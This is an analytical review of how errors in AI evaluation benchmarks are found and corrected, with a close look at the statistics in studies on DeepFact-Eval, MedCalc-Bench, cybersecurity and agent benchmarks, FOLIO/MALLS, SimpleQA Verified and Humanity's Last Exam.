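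At most 23 of the 56 errors in Round 0 can have been on true claims, so the experts missed at least 33 of the 120 planted errors. The conclusion that specialists often miss errors in their own fields therefore holds however the 56 errors were split between true claims and planted errors. By the end, the experts also caught at least 20 more planted errors than in Round 0, because at most 23 of their 43 additional right answers can have been on true claims.

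The final 90.9% is harder to interpret. If the 13 remaining errors are all planted errors that the experts still missed, the experts accepted every true claim and caught 89% of the false ones. If all 13 are true claims that the experts rejected, they caught every planted error but accepted only 10 of the 23 true claims, or 43%. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Without separate accuracy figures for true and false claims, the overall 90.9% can't be applied to the other 478 test claims, most of which are supported.

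### How the experts used the agents' advice

Huang and colleagues also recorded whether the expert and the agent were right before each audit, and whether the expert was right afterwards. The totals match those of Round 1, so the agent here is SmolAgents. The claim counts follow from the published percentages.

| Expert before | Agent | Expert after | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 | 44.8% |
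| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 2.8% |

SmolAgents was right about 104 of the 143 claims (72.7%), so experts who always adopted its verdict would have scored the same. The experts reached 80.4% by choosing when to follow it, so their own judgment improved accuracy. They would have reached 88.8% if they had settled every dispute correctly.

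The table gives some evidence that experts responded to whether the agent was correct, not just to how confident, well written and heavily cited its argument was. Experts adopted the agent's verdict in 32 of the 40 cases (80%) where they were wrong and the agent was right, but in only 4 of the 23 (17%) where they were right and the agent was wrong. If only writing style mattered, the two rates should be about equal.

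But the large share of planted errors complicates this comparison as well. When the agent and an expert disagree about a claim with a planted error, the agent's advice is good if it is to reject the claim and bad if it is to accept it. Experts who found criticism more convincing than reassurance would therefore adopt most of the good advice and little of the bad. If planted errors made up the same share of the 63 disputes as of all the micro-golds, choosing "unsupported" every time would have settled about 53 disputes correctly, compared with the experts' 51.

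So the results fit experts who weighed the evidence, but they also fit experts who followed a crude rule that happened to suit the test. A test with as many true claims as false ones would separate the two explanations. An agent that argued for wrong verdicts as carefully as for right ones would also help, since SmolAgents was the weakest of the three challengers and its bad arguments may have been easy to spot. In that first audit round, experts didn't have to write their own rationale when they changed a label, a requirement that began in Round 2.

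The expert and the agent both got 16 claims wrong, and an audit of their disagreements cannot catch these shared errors. All 16 stayed wrong in Round 1. Only 13 micro-golds were still wrong after Round 3, so the later challengers must have led to the correction of at least three of the 16. Changing the challenger can therefore reduce shared errors, although the two later challengers had the same design and could easily have missed the same errors.

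### Whether a second look would have been enough

Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, the team's account for general readers, attributes the improvement to the difference between the two tasks. Experts who start from nothing have to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a judgement, while auditors only have to compare two finished arguments.

This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The experts worked on the same claims up to four times, and the team describes these repeated visits as a way to encourage careful reconsideration. Some of the improvement could come from the extra time, or from learning that somebody disputed a label. In Round 1, experts had been wrong about 40 of the 63 disputed micro-golds, so they would have known where to look from a bare list of the disputed claims.

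The study reports no round in which experts rechecked their labels without an agent's argument. The 16 shared errors, none of which the experts corrected, can't substitute for such a round because the agent agreed with those labels, so experts had no reason under the protocol to reopen them.

A control group could have received the same disputed claims and the same amount of time, with a note that the label was in doubt but no verdict or rationale. If those experts had also reached about 80% accuracy, the agent's evidence would have contributed little beyond pointing to the right claims. It probably contributed more, because accuracy kept rising as the challengers improved. But the experts also became more familiar with the claims over the same rounds, which could explain the rise instead.

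### Agents in place of expert auditors

Expert auditors are expensive, so Huang and colleagues tested whether the three agents could audit instead. Each agent first checked the micro-golds alone. It then audited each of the other two agents by choosing between its own answer and the other agent's.

In every pairing, the audited labels were more accurate than the audited agent alone. This is weak evidence for auditing when the auditor is the stronger agent, since it could achieve the same improvement by ignoring the weaker agent and keeping its own answers. The two versions of DeepFact-Eval provide better evidence, because whichever version was the auditor, the audited labels were more accurate than either version alone. Each version must therefore have corrected some of the other's errors.

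It also made little difference which agent in a pair did the judging. SmolAgents auditing the GPT-5 version of DeepFact-Eval did about as well as the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the evidence the two agents have found limits the results, and that better benchmarks will depend on verifiers that find more evidence.

This is in tension with the claim that experts audit better than they label. If skill in judging matters little, the experts may have improved mainly because they had better evidence, and an agent with the same evidence might have done as well. The relevant test is whether experts are more accurate than the agent they are auditing. In Round 1 they were, by 7.7 points. The discussion of Rounds 2 and 3 compares the experts with their own earlier accuracy, not with DeepFact-Eval's accuracy on the same micro-golds. The second comparison would show how much the experts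 were still adding.

### Auditing fewer disputes, or applying a stricter rule

The team used the recorded rulings to estimate what would have happened if the experts had audited only a random sample of the disputes and left the other labels unchanged.

| Share of disputes audited | After Round 1 | After Round 2 | After Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66.4% | 68.5% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 72.0% | 76.2% | 85.3% |
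| 75% | 73.4% | 81.8% | 89.5% |
| 100% | 80.4% | 85.3% | 90.9% |

The Round 1 results follow mostly from the share of disputes audited. Auditing every dispute corrected a net 28 micro-golds, so auditing a random quarter should correct about seven, and the replay gives eight. The later columns are more informative because a label missed in one audit can come up again in the next. Auditing three-quarters of the disputes ended only two claims short of auditing them all.

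This suggests that a maintainer with a limited budget can skip some disputes without much lasting harm, as long as new challengers keep arriving. However, the replay assumes that the experts would have ruled the same way on a label they had never audited, and their familiarity with a claim may well have affected their later rulings.

A second variation accepted a change only if an agent auditor agreed with the expert. This raised accuracy after Round 2 from 86% to 88% but lowered it after Round 3 from 90.9% to 90.2%. The differences are about three claims after Round 2 and one after Round 3, too few to tell whether the stricter rule helps.

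### DeepFact-Eval on the benchmark it helped to label

Huang and colleagues then compared verifiers using the Round 3 labels. FIRE, SAFE, FactCheck-GPT and VeriScore are established fact-checking programs that test small factual statements against search results. GPT-Researcher is an open-source research agent that the team adapted to check claims.

| Verifier | Underlying model | Challenged the labels? | Accuracy |
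|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | Yes, Round 3 | 87.2% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-4.1 | Yes, Round 2 | 83.4% |
| DeepFact-Eval | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 81.5% |
| DeepFact-Eval | Qwen3-32B | No | 72.5% |
| GPT-Researcher | GPT-4.1 | No | 69.1% |
| SmolAgents | GPT-4.1 | Yes, Round 1 | 68.8% |
| FIRE | GPT-4.1 | No | 58.5% |
| SAFE | GPT-4.1 | No | 55.9% |
| FactCheck-GPT | GPT-4.1 | No | 55.0% |
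| VeriScore | GPT-4.1 | No | 52.5% |

The four established programs, SAFE, FactCheck-GPT, VeriScore and FIRE, all scored below the roughly 60% that a verifier would get by accepting every claim. SAFE, FactCheck-GPT and VeriScore split a sentence into small statements and judge each one separately. FIRE doesn't split sentences itself, so the team extracted the statements for it. For all four, the team counted the whole sentence as unsupported if any part failed. Long sentences have many parts that can fail, and the programs accepted only 37% to 58% of the supported claims. GPT-Researcher accepted 98.9% of the supported claims but also about three-quarters of the unsupported ones.

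Two versions of DeepFact-Eval helped produce the labels used to score it, which is an obvious objection to its lead. When its verdict differed from a label, an expert considered its argument and sometimes changed the label, whereas GPT-Researcher and VeriScore lost a point.

The effect on the labels could be large. The experts had to rule on 182 claims in Round 3, but the GPT-5 version's verdicts differ from only about 79 of the final labels. Some of the other hundred or so disputes must have been between "inconclusive" and "contradictory", which the scoring treats as the same. The rest ended with a label that matches DeepFact-Eval's verdict. The paper doesn't report how many disputes were of each kind, or how often the experts accepted a challenge on claims other than the micro-golds.

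Audit-then-score is meant to prevent this imbalance by letting every system object before it is scored. Huang and colleagues didn't do that for the comparison. They explain that they ran no further rounds because no other verifier beat DeepFact-Eval on the micro-golds, and they call the release "frozen" in the abstract of the published version. Yet a verifier can be worse overall and still be right in a particular dispute. SmolAgents was the weakest of the three challengers, but its objections led to the largest gain of any round.

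The micro-gold result is still a good reply to the objection, because the answers to those claims come from how the team made them, not from any challenger. The table has more evidence against the objection. DeepFact-Eval with Gemini 2.5 Pro never challenged a label, yet it scored within two points of the GPT-4.1 version that did. But it uses the same search procedure, so it may benefit from labels that rest on the kind of sources that procedure finds. SmolAgents did challenge the labels and still scored slightly below GPT-Researcher, which didn't.

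But SmolAgents was also at a disadvantage, because the team had used it as the automatic checker to choose risky claims for the test set. The set therefore overrepresents claims that SmolAgents had flagged as doubtful, including true claims flagged by mistake, and its score would probably be higher on an ordinary sample.

The missing audits could matter for GPT-Researcher, the closest rival. It trails the GPT-4.1 version of DeepFact-Eval by 14.3 points, or about 89 claims. Each time an auditor overturned a label that DeepFact-Eval had matched and GPT-Researcher had not, GPT-Researcher would gain a correct claim and DeepFact-Eval would lose one. About 45 such rulings would close the gap.

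GPT-Researcher disagrees with 192 labels, nearly always by accepting a claim labeled unsupported. If it missed planted errors as often as it missed other unsupported claims, about 90 of the 192 are planted errors, and it is wrong about those. To erase DeepFact-Eval's lead, it would have to be right in almost half of the remaining cases, with both DeepFact-Eval and the label wrong each time. This seems unlikely because experts had already reconsidered many of those labels. DeepFact-Eval's lead is probably real but smaller than 14.3 points.

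When the team resampled the reports, DeepFact-Eval led GPT-Researcher by 14.7 points (95% confidence interval 7.4 to 23.3) and SmolAgents by 15.0 points (9.5 to 20.5). The lead therefore doesn't depend on a few reports. But resampling can't rule out labels that favor DeepFact-Eval throughout the benchmark, because every resampled set would have the same bias. DeepFact-Eval's results on other datasets avoid that bias, but the team didn't run the rival verifiers on those datasets.

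About a month after the last round, the experts checked the benchmark again. Their new labels for the ordinary claims matched their earlier ones 92.7% of the time. They could see all the agents' verdicts and rationales, so the check shows that their judgements were stable but not that they were independent of the agents. The experts also learned which claims were micro-golds and how the team had made them, and they confirmed 142 of the 143 answers.

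Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can gradually fit a benchmark to how its challengers reason and search, and they plan to have experts re-audit it once enough labels have changed. A more direct check would be to audit the rival verifiers' disagreements with the labels, as the protocol promises. At the pace of Round 3, auditing all 192 of GPT-Researcher's disagreements would take about 24 expert hours.

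## How well models find and repair faulty benchmark items

Huang and colleagues' agents corrected some of each other's errors, but mostly on planted false claims. Other groups have tested whether AI models can find accidental faults in benchmarks for medicine, cybersecurity, software and logic.

### Recomputing medical scores

Doctors use standard formulas to turn a patient's data into a risk score. MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can do this from a written case report, and its test set has 1,047 questions covering 55 formulas. Its makers produced the labels partly by machine, using GPT-4 to extract the relevant values from each report and a script to combine them. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, checked these labels in three phases.

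In the first phase, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the report, the question, the stored label, and the values and formula behind the label, and it could search the web. It checked each label five times, and a label counted as a likely error if at least four runs rejected it. This flagged 279 labels, or 26.6%. In one case, GPT-4 had mistaken a hemoglobin reading of 17.1 for the patient's albumin, although an albumin level of 17.1 is physiologically impossible. The report didn't give an albumin level, so the question had no answer.

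In the second phase, the same model was given only the report and the question, so the old label couldn't influence its answer. It could run code, and it could answer "unknown" if the report lacked the necessary information. A new label generally required the same answer from four of five runs. The model produced new labels for 887 questions, of which 220 differed from the old label by more than 5% and another 66 were "unknown". These 286 questions make up 27.3% of the test set, and Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the labels are probably wrong or impossible to compute. The similar total from the first phase is weak support for this, because both phases used the same model.

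In the third phase, three physicians on the research team computed the answers to 50 questions, in most cases without seeing either label. Only one physician answered each question. The new label matched the physician's answer in 37 cases (74%) and the old label in 10 (20%).

Ye and colleagues chose the 50 questions from those on which the two labels differed most, so neither percentage is the accuracy of a full set of labels. The gap across the whole benchmark must be smaller, because where the labels agree, they are both right or both wrong. If the same percentages held for all 286 flagged questions, and both labels were right on the 601 questions where they agreed, the old labels would be right on 74% of the 887 questions and the new ones on 92%, a gap of 17 points instead of 54.

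The physicians' answers also cast doubt on the claim that at least 27% of the test set's labels are wrong. If 20% of the old labels on all the flagged questions were right, about 229 would be wrong, or 22% of the test set. The true share could still be higher than 27%, because physicians checked none of the 601 agreements and none of the 160 questions for which the runs produced no new label. In an appendix, the paper treats those 160 as agreements.

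### Effects on scores and training

Four leading models of early 2026 scored between 62.5% and 69.4% on the 887 questions when graded against the old labels. The corrected labels raised their scores by 16 to 23 points. Part of this increase comes from a rule change, because a model that declined to answer could never match an old label but can match a new one. The 887 questions also exclude the 160 that Gemini couldn't settle, which are probably harder than average. Gemini supplied nearly all the new labels, so a model that makes the same mistakes as Gemini would get undeserved credit.

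Developers also use benchmark labels to train models. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 questions. They rewarded one copy for matching the old labels and the other for matching the new ones. Both copies started at 28% on the physicians' 50 questions. Training on the old labels raised the score to 38.4%, and training on the new labels raised it to 51.9%.

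That 13.5-point advantage amounts to about seven questions. The published 95% interval, 10.6 to 16.6 points, looks too narrow for so few questions and probably reflects only variation between stages of training. On the 887 questions the advantage was 8.7 points, but the same pipeline had produced both the training labels and nearly all the test labels. On two later revisions of MedCalc-Bench, posted by one of its original makers, the advantage was only 0.2 to 1.9 points. Better labels probably did improve training, but the measured benefit depends heavily on whose labels are used for testing.

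### When most models reject the stored answer

Recomputing every label takes several model runs per question. Checking only the questions where models agree on an answer that differs from the label takes less work. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* did this using ten models' answers to 48,662 questions from eight cybersecurity benchmarks. It flagged a question if at least half of the models with readable answers agreed on such an answer.

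This produced 1,140 flags. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of them against official vulnerability databases, technical standards and similar sources. It found 238 wrong labels (23.8%), 653 false alarms and 16 cases where both the stored answer and the models' answer were wrong. It left the other 91 undecided. Two people checked 50 of these rulings and confirmed 46. Of the other four, two were errors and two could not be settled from the cited evidence.

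Some of the confirmed errors are simple. For example, one question asks for the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data, and the stored answer is 60 instead of 52. But the models' shared answer was wrong in about two-thirds of the checked cases, so agreement among models is only a reason to check a label.

To get from the precision of the flags to the error rate of the whole benchmark, one also needs the share of items flagged, *f*, and the recall, *r*, which is the share of all wrong labels that the flags catch. With *p* for precision, the error rate is

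$$e = \frac{f\,p}{r}$$

In the cybersecurity audit, *f* is 2.3%, and *p* is 25.5% if it includes the 16 cases where both answers were wrong. If the flags caught every wrong label, the error rate would be about 0.6%. If they caught only one in ten, it would be about 6%. The actual rate is unknown because the audit didn't cover the stored answers to unflagged questions.

### Cross-checking the parts of a software task

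A task in a benchmark for AI agents usually consists of an instruction, a reference solution, a program that grades the result and a computing environment. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, a system in which a language model reads all four parts together and looks for contradictions.

Tu and colleagues ran it on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that had already been through several rounds of human review. The benchmark's developers confirmed 12 faults. In one task, the instruction required a list of drugs written as chemical formulas in a text notation, but the grading program checked for the name "Foscarnet", so an agent that followed the instruction would have failed.

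These 12 faults show that the system finds real errors, but not how many it misses, because Tu and colleagues discovered them through their own auditing. BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, allows a better test because experts had independently revised 17 of its 50 re-reviewed tasks. Tu and colleagues divided those revisions into 24 separate issues.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar system, Auto Benchmark Audit, on the same two benchmarks and on Terminal-Bench 2, whose maintainers had proposed their own fixes without seeing the audit. The auditor can open files and run commands, and in one mode it also reads records of agents attempting the task. All single-model results below use Claude Opus 4.6.

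| Known faults | Auditor | Exact matches | Exact or partial matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIXBench, 24 issues from expert revisions | BenchGuard, one model | 13 | 19 |
| | BenchGuard, five models combined | 20 | 23 |
| | Auto Benchmark Audit | 15 | 19 |
| Terminal-Bench 2, 21 issues from maintainers' fixes | Auto Benchmark Audit | 14 | 17 |
| ScienceAgentBench, 12 author-confirmed faults | BenchGuard, one model | 10 | 11 |
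| | BenchGuard, five models combined | 11 | 12 |
| | Auto Benchmark Audit | 10 | 11 |

The two systems perform about equally with one model. Combining five models increases the number of exact matches on BIXBench from 13 to 20 but also produces 383 findings for 50 tasks, many of them duplicates. The model runs cost less than $15, so most of the expense is the experts' time reviewing the findings.

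A finding can be correct even if it matches no known issue. In one BIXBench task, the reference program removes two samples that the instruction never mentions. All five models reported this, but the experts had not. Tu and colleagues therefore call the share of findings that match known issues a rate of agreement with the experts, not precision.

### One task in four

Wang and colleagues then applied Auto Benchmark Audit, now running on Claude Opus 4.7, to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged a major issue in 25.7% of the tasks. The share ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety benchmarks, where grading often depends on another model's judgement.

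This 25.7% is the share of tasks flagged (*f* in the formula above). A manual review of 56 major findings upheld 73% under a strict standard and 91% when partly correct findings counted. Multiplying 25.7% by these two rates gives a rough estimate that 19% to 23% of the tasks have a real major issue that the audit caught. But the 56 findings came from only 12 of the 168 benchmarks, and one task can have several findings, so precision for tasks may differ from precision for findings.

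Few of these issues may involve a wrong stored answer, because a task also counts as faulty if its instructions are ambiguous, necessary software is missing or the grading program rejects valid solutions. In mathematics, about 65% of the major issues concerned the instructions. The 25.7% therefore can't be compared directly with the 27.3% for MedCalc-Bench, which concerns stored answers.

### Why scores rise when flagged items are deleted

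When Wang and colleagues removed flagged tasks, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Faulty tasks may not account for the whole increase, because removing sound but hard tasks also raises the average.

Suppose a model solves 67 of 100 tasks, and an audit flags 20. Ten of the flagged tasks are impossible, and the model fails them all. The other ten are sound but difficult, and it solves three. Deleting all 20 raises the score from 67% to 80% (64 of 80). Deleting only the impossible ones raises it to 74% (67 of 90). Almost half of the 13-point increase comes from removing sound tasks.

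Some of this is likely in practice because complicated tasks give an auditor more to object to and an agent more ways to fail. An auditor that reads records of failed attempts may also be biased toward blaming the task. Wang and colleagues tested for this bias and report that agents' failures did not drive the additional findings. Their test doesn't rule out complexity as a cause of both failures and flags.

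Repairing flagged items instead of deleting them keeps the difficult ones in the benchmark. Ye and colleagues repaired the 66 unanswerable medical questions by changing their labels to "unknown". When repair is impossible, maintainers can have people check which flagged items are faulty before deleting any.

### Checking every formula

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) provides the most complete error count. The two datasets pair English sentences with formulas in first-order logic, a precise notation for statements such as "every student has a teacher". Two people reviewed all 275 items in FOLIO's validation set and the first 100 in MALLS's test set, rather than only flagged items. They found wrong formulas in 42.5% of the FOLIO items and 42% of the MALLS items.

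These figures are the share of reviewed items that contain errors, not the share that were flagged. They depend on what counts as an item. In FOLIO, 73 of the 275 items are short stories of about six sentences each, and a story counts as wrong if even one sentence is badly translated.

With the corrections, three models scored 11 to 23 points higher on FOLIO and 16 to 20 points higher on MALLS. The reviewers had not seen the models' answers, so they could not have favored a model in the way a disagreement audit does. But the models also received a corrected list of the symbols to use in the formulas, so the corrected answers may not account for the whole increase.

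Brunello and colleagues then used the corrected data to test whether a model could help reviewers find faulty items. Given a sentence and its stored formula, the model labeled the formula correct, incorrect or uncertain, and proposed a replacement unless the label was correct. A simulated reviewer checked the items labeled uncertain first, then those labeled incorrect, and fixed every error. With Gemma 4, the formulas reached 90% accuracy after the reviewer had checked about 20% of FOLIO or 5% of MALLS. Checking the original items in random order would have required going through about 76% of either dataset.

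The savings come partly from the order of review and partly from the model's replacements, which had already corrected many formulas before the review began. A real reviewer would also make some mistakes. Brunello and colleagues tested how often the model might introduce errors by running the same procedure on 213 formulas already known to be correct, and it made at most 5% of them incorrect.

About half of the items received the verdict "correct", and more than 97% of those were correct. A maintainer could skip human review by publishing only this half. Brunello and colleagues warn that doing so might discard the most difficult items, which is also the problem with deleting flagged tasks.

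### Hiding or showing the old label

Ye and colleagues hid the old label during recomputation so that the model would not defer to it. Brunello and colleagues' results seem to favor the opposite approach. The version of their procedure in which the model ignored the stored formula, wrote its own and judged that did worse than the version that started from the stored formula.

The two results are compatible because the second version discarded the stored formula without comparing it with the new one. Ye and colleagues did compare them, and used disagreement between two separate attempts as their main sign of an error. The stored formula can also be a useful starting point when the model often makes mistakes. Even when judged against the corrected formulas, Gemma 4 translated only 74% of the FOLIO items correctly.

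No study here compares showing the auditor the old label from the start with hiding it until the auditor has reached a verdict to compare with it. For factual claims, combining the two approaches seems sensible. The auditor could first reach a verdict without the label and then read the stored rationale, which may cite a source that the auditor's search missed.

### Repeated runs, abstention and independent models

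Combining several audits can reduce either false alarms or missed faults, depending on how many must agree. Ye and colleagues required agreement from four of five runs to reduce false alarms, while Tu and colleagues reduced missed faults by counting an issue as found if any of five models reported it. If five independent runs each catch a real fault 60% of the time and wrongly flag a sound item 10% of the time, requiring four to agree catches only 34% of the faults but flags almost no sound items. Accepting a flag from any one run catches 99% of the faults but also flags 41% of the sound items.

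Runs of the same model aren't independent, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. If the model misunderstands a scoring rule, it will probably do so in all five runs, and the vote will make the mistake look certain. Using different models offers better protection, and on BIXBench each of the five models contributed findings that the others missed. But in the cybersecurity audit, even a majority of ten models was usually wrong when it contradicted the stored answer.

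Letting the auditor abstain helps reviewers decide which items to check first. In Brunello and colleagues' study, accuracy was lowest among the items the model called uncertain. In the medical study, forcing an answer would also have replaced one invented number with another. The results must still report abstentions, because leaving out the 160 unsettled medical questions makes the remaining benchmark look cleaner and probably easier.

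The auditor should also come from a different model family than the systems being scored. In the cybersecurity audit, GPT-5.4 helped flag items, ruled on those flags, and appeared in the rankings. It also graded all the models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested as a substitute grader, agreed with 99.6% of GPT-5.4's decisions, and GPT-5.4 scored only 0.22 points higher under its own grading. These results are reassuring about the grading but not necessarily about the audit, because deciding whether a stored answer is true is much harder than checking whether another answer matches it.

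### What counts as human confirmation

The studies all cite human confirmation, but some kinds are much stronger than others. The Terminal-Bench 2 fixes are strong evidence because the maintainers made them without seeing the audit. The physicians' 50 answers are also fairly strong evidence, since most were given blind, though a second physician might have disagreed. An earlier check in the same study is weak because one physician picked seven flagged labels and read the model's criticism of each before agreeing with all seven criticisms.

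People can also check every item instead of only the flagged ones. In *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) had people review all 1,000 items of a benchmark in which models judge whether records of AI agents' actions are safe. Automatic filters had already screened the items. The reviewers changed five of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts but corrected more detailed labels, such as the source of the risk, in 129 of about 500 unsafe records. A low error rate in a simple label is therefore weak evidence that more detailed labels on the same items are accurate.

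### Which findings apply to factual claims

The software studies apply most directly when a benchmark stores evidence for its labels. BenchGuard found mismatches between an instruction and a grading program, and a similar system could look for mismatches between a label and its cited abstract. It would probably catch cases like SciFact's CHEK2 claim, where the abstract doesn't support the label, but it would not catch a label that repeats an error in its source.

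Computation can help check answers in the medical and logic studies, which is not true of most factual benchmarks. A formula determines the risk score once someone has extracted the right values, and a program can check whether two logical formulas are equivalent. No such procedure can settle whether the literature supports a claim about reinforcement learning, so the high repair success rates in these studies may be too optimistic for research claims.

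Their findings about unclear questions apply better to factual claims. The physicians in Ye and colleagues' study often couldn't tell whether a score should describe the patient on arrival or at discharge. Official guidance on converting methadone doses has also changed, so the same dose can have two defensible answers. Factual claims that lack a date or a definition raise the same problems, and an auditor needs a way to report that a claim is unclear without choosing a verdict.

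The cybersecurity questions are the closest to factual claims because the auditor had to search for evidence. They are still easier to check than most research claims, since official databases cover much of the field. But one vulnerability's database record contained two conflicting severity assessments. The stored answer matched one, and the models' answers matched the other. GPT-5.4 judged the stored answer wrong because the description supported only the milder assessment. Under Huang and colleagues' definitions, a conflict between equally credible sources might instead be labeled "inconclusive".

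None of the percentages will necessarily hold for a new benchmark. Brunello and colleagues advise testing an auditor on a small human-checked set before using it on new data. For factual claims, that set should include randomly chosen items that the auditor did not flag.

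## How published benchmarks have been corrected, rebuilt or replaced

Maintainers who find faulty items can correct them, delete them, write new questions or replace the whole benchmark. They usually make other changes at the same time, often to keep the benchmark difficult, so it is hard to tell how much the better labels alone affected scores.

### The 3% estimate for SimpleQA

OpenAI published SimpleQA with an estimate of the benchmark's error rate. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), a third annotator answered 1,000 randomly chosen questions and differed from the stored answer on 56. The team inspected those 56 and traced half to mistakes by the annotator or the automatic grader. The other 28 were real faults in the benchmark, such as ambiguous wording or websites that contradict each other. That gives an error rate of 2.8%, which OpenAI rounded to 3%.

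With 28 faults in 1,000 questions, sampling error alone allows a true rate between about 1.9% and 4.0%. The check was also a disagreement audit, with a person as the challenger, so it could not catch errors that all three annotators shared. The 3% estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

Haas and colleagues at Google built SimpleQA Verified to fix SimpleQA's wrong labels, repetitive questions and uneven mix of topics. SimpleQA had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, for example. The table lists the team's filtering steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score after each.

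| Step | Removed | Left | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | – | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 1,231 | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove questions with similar meaning | 224 | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 207 | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove sources whose publishers restrict AI crawlers | 809 | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and answer types | 637 | 1,218 | 54.0 |
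| Resolve conflicting sources, non-numeric answers | 101 | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Resolve conflicting sources, numeric answers | 44 | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Add acceptable ranges to numeric answers | 0 | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that leading models all get right | 73 | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Only 145 of the 3,326 removals came from the two steps aimed at conflicting sources. In those steps, Haas and colleagues compared the original reference pages with the answers of several models that could search the web. They deleted questions that were clearly ambiguous or had more than one distinct answer, and corrected answers and links where they could. For numeric answers, they used a 5% margin around the stored answer to decide which questions to drop.

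Those 145 questions are 12% of the 1,218 that had survived until then, about four times OpenAI's estimated error rate of 2.8%. They also outnumber the roughly 121 faulty questions that OpenAI's rate would imply for all of SimpleQA. Haas and colleagues may have applied a stricter standard, but the earlier steps had also raised the share of faulty questions. When choosing among similar questions, they preferred ones on which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all been marked wrong. This favors questions whose stored answers are wrong, as SimpleQA's original difficulty rule did. The 12% is therefore not an estimate of SimpleQA's original error rate.

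### Why the scores barely moved

Both versions use the same measure, F1, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If a model attempts *T* of *N* questions and gets *C* right, the formula simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{N+T}$$

A wrong guess therefore costs more than a refusal, because it adds to *T*.

Across the 13 models tested, F1 was on average only 0.3 points lower on SimpleQA Verified than on SimpleQA, but the faults in SimpleQA had still affected scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 4.4 points during the three steps that dealt with conflicting sources and numeric ranges, then lost 2.8 when Haas and colleagues removed 73 easy questions. They removed these questions because cleaning had made the benchmark easier and they wanted to leave developers room to improve.

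The choice of hard questions probably affected some models more than others. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored significantly lower on the new set, by 3.5 to 4.4 points. As a result, DeepSeek R1 overtook Claude Opus 4, and o4-mini overtook Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o was one of the three models used to filter for hard questions, and the two Claude models are successors of another. The changes in rank may be due more to this filter than to better labels, although Gemini 2.5 Flash, a successor of the third filter model, lost only 1.4 points.

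Haas and colleagues also revised the automatic grader. To find its weak spots, they had it grade each response ten times, and then they read the responses whose grades varied most. They now instruct it to ignore extra information that doesn't contradict the stored answer, which addresses the problem of correct but wordy answers. A response that lists several candidates now counts as an attempt only if it gives one as its final answer.

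The acceptable range for a numerical answer depends on its size. Counts up to 50 must match exactly, medium-sized quantities get a margin of about 1%, and those above 10,000 get about 5%. The 5% margin seems too generous for some questions. One asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The stored answer is 2,111,578, but anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157 passes, so a model that guesses 2.1 million gets full credit.

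### SimpleQA Verified after its release

Scores have since risen quickly. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy rose from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, lists a best score of 94%. This figure is plain accuracy, so it can't be directly compared with the F1 scores in the 2025 paper.

A score of 94% leaves 60 questions on which the model's answer doesn't match the stored one. If 3% of the stored answers were still wrong and the model matched none of them, half of those 60 apparent errors would be due to mistakes in the benchmark. There appears to be no published audit of the Verified labels that would show how many are wrong, and the remaining questions matter more as models' scores approach 100%.

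The reported problems concern the conditions of testing. Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct's training data included the benchmark's questions. It also found that models differed greatly in how often they declined to answer: Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI added an instruction telling models to guess and retired its earlier scores, but left the labels unchanged. Across the models it retested, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%.

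Another dispute is over what counts as declining to answer. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean benchmark of the same type, reports that the SimpleQA-style grader marks responses "not attempted" too readily. KoSimpleQA counts a response as incorrect if it invents an excuse, such as a claim that no clear records exist. The grading prompt for SimpleQA Verified treats some similar responses as "not attempted", such as a statement that the model cannot find how many children Barack Obama has. Such responses lower a model's F1 score more under the Korean rule.

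### Humanity's Last Exam and its error reports

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has a longer record of corrections. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built it because leading models already scored above 90% on older tests, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). It covers many academic subjects and includes both factual questions and problems that require long calculations.

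Scale AI ran a public bug bounty for Humanity's Last Exam, seeking significant errors that made a question invalid or inaccurate. The bounty ended on March 21, 2025, and the team finalized the set at 2,500 questions on April 3. Scale Labs, which publishes the results, says the team removed every error the public had correctly flagged. Scale Labs moved the previous scores to a "Legacy" section and noted that models performed about the same as before.

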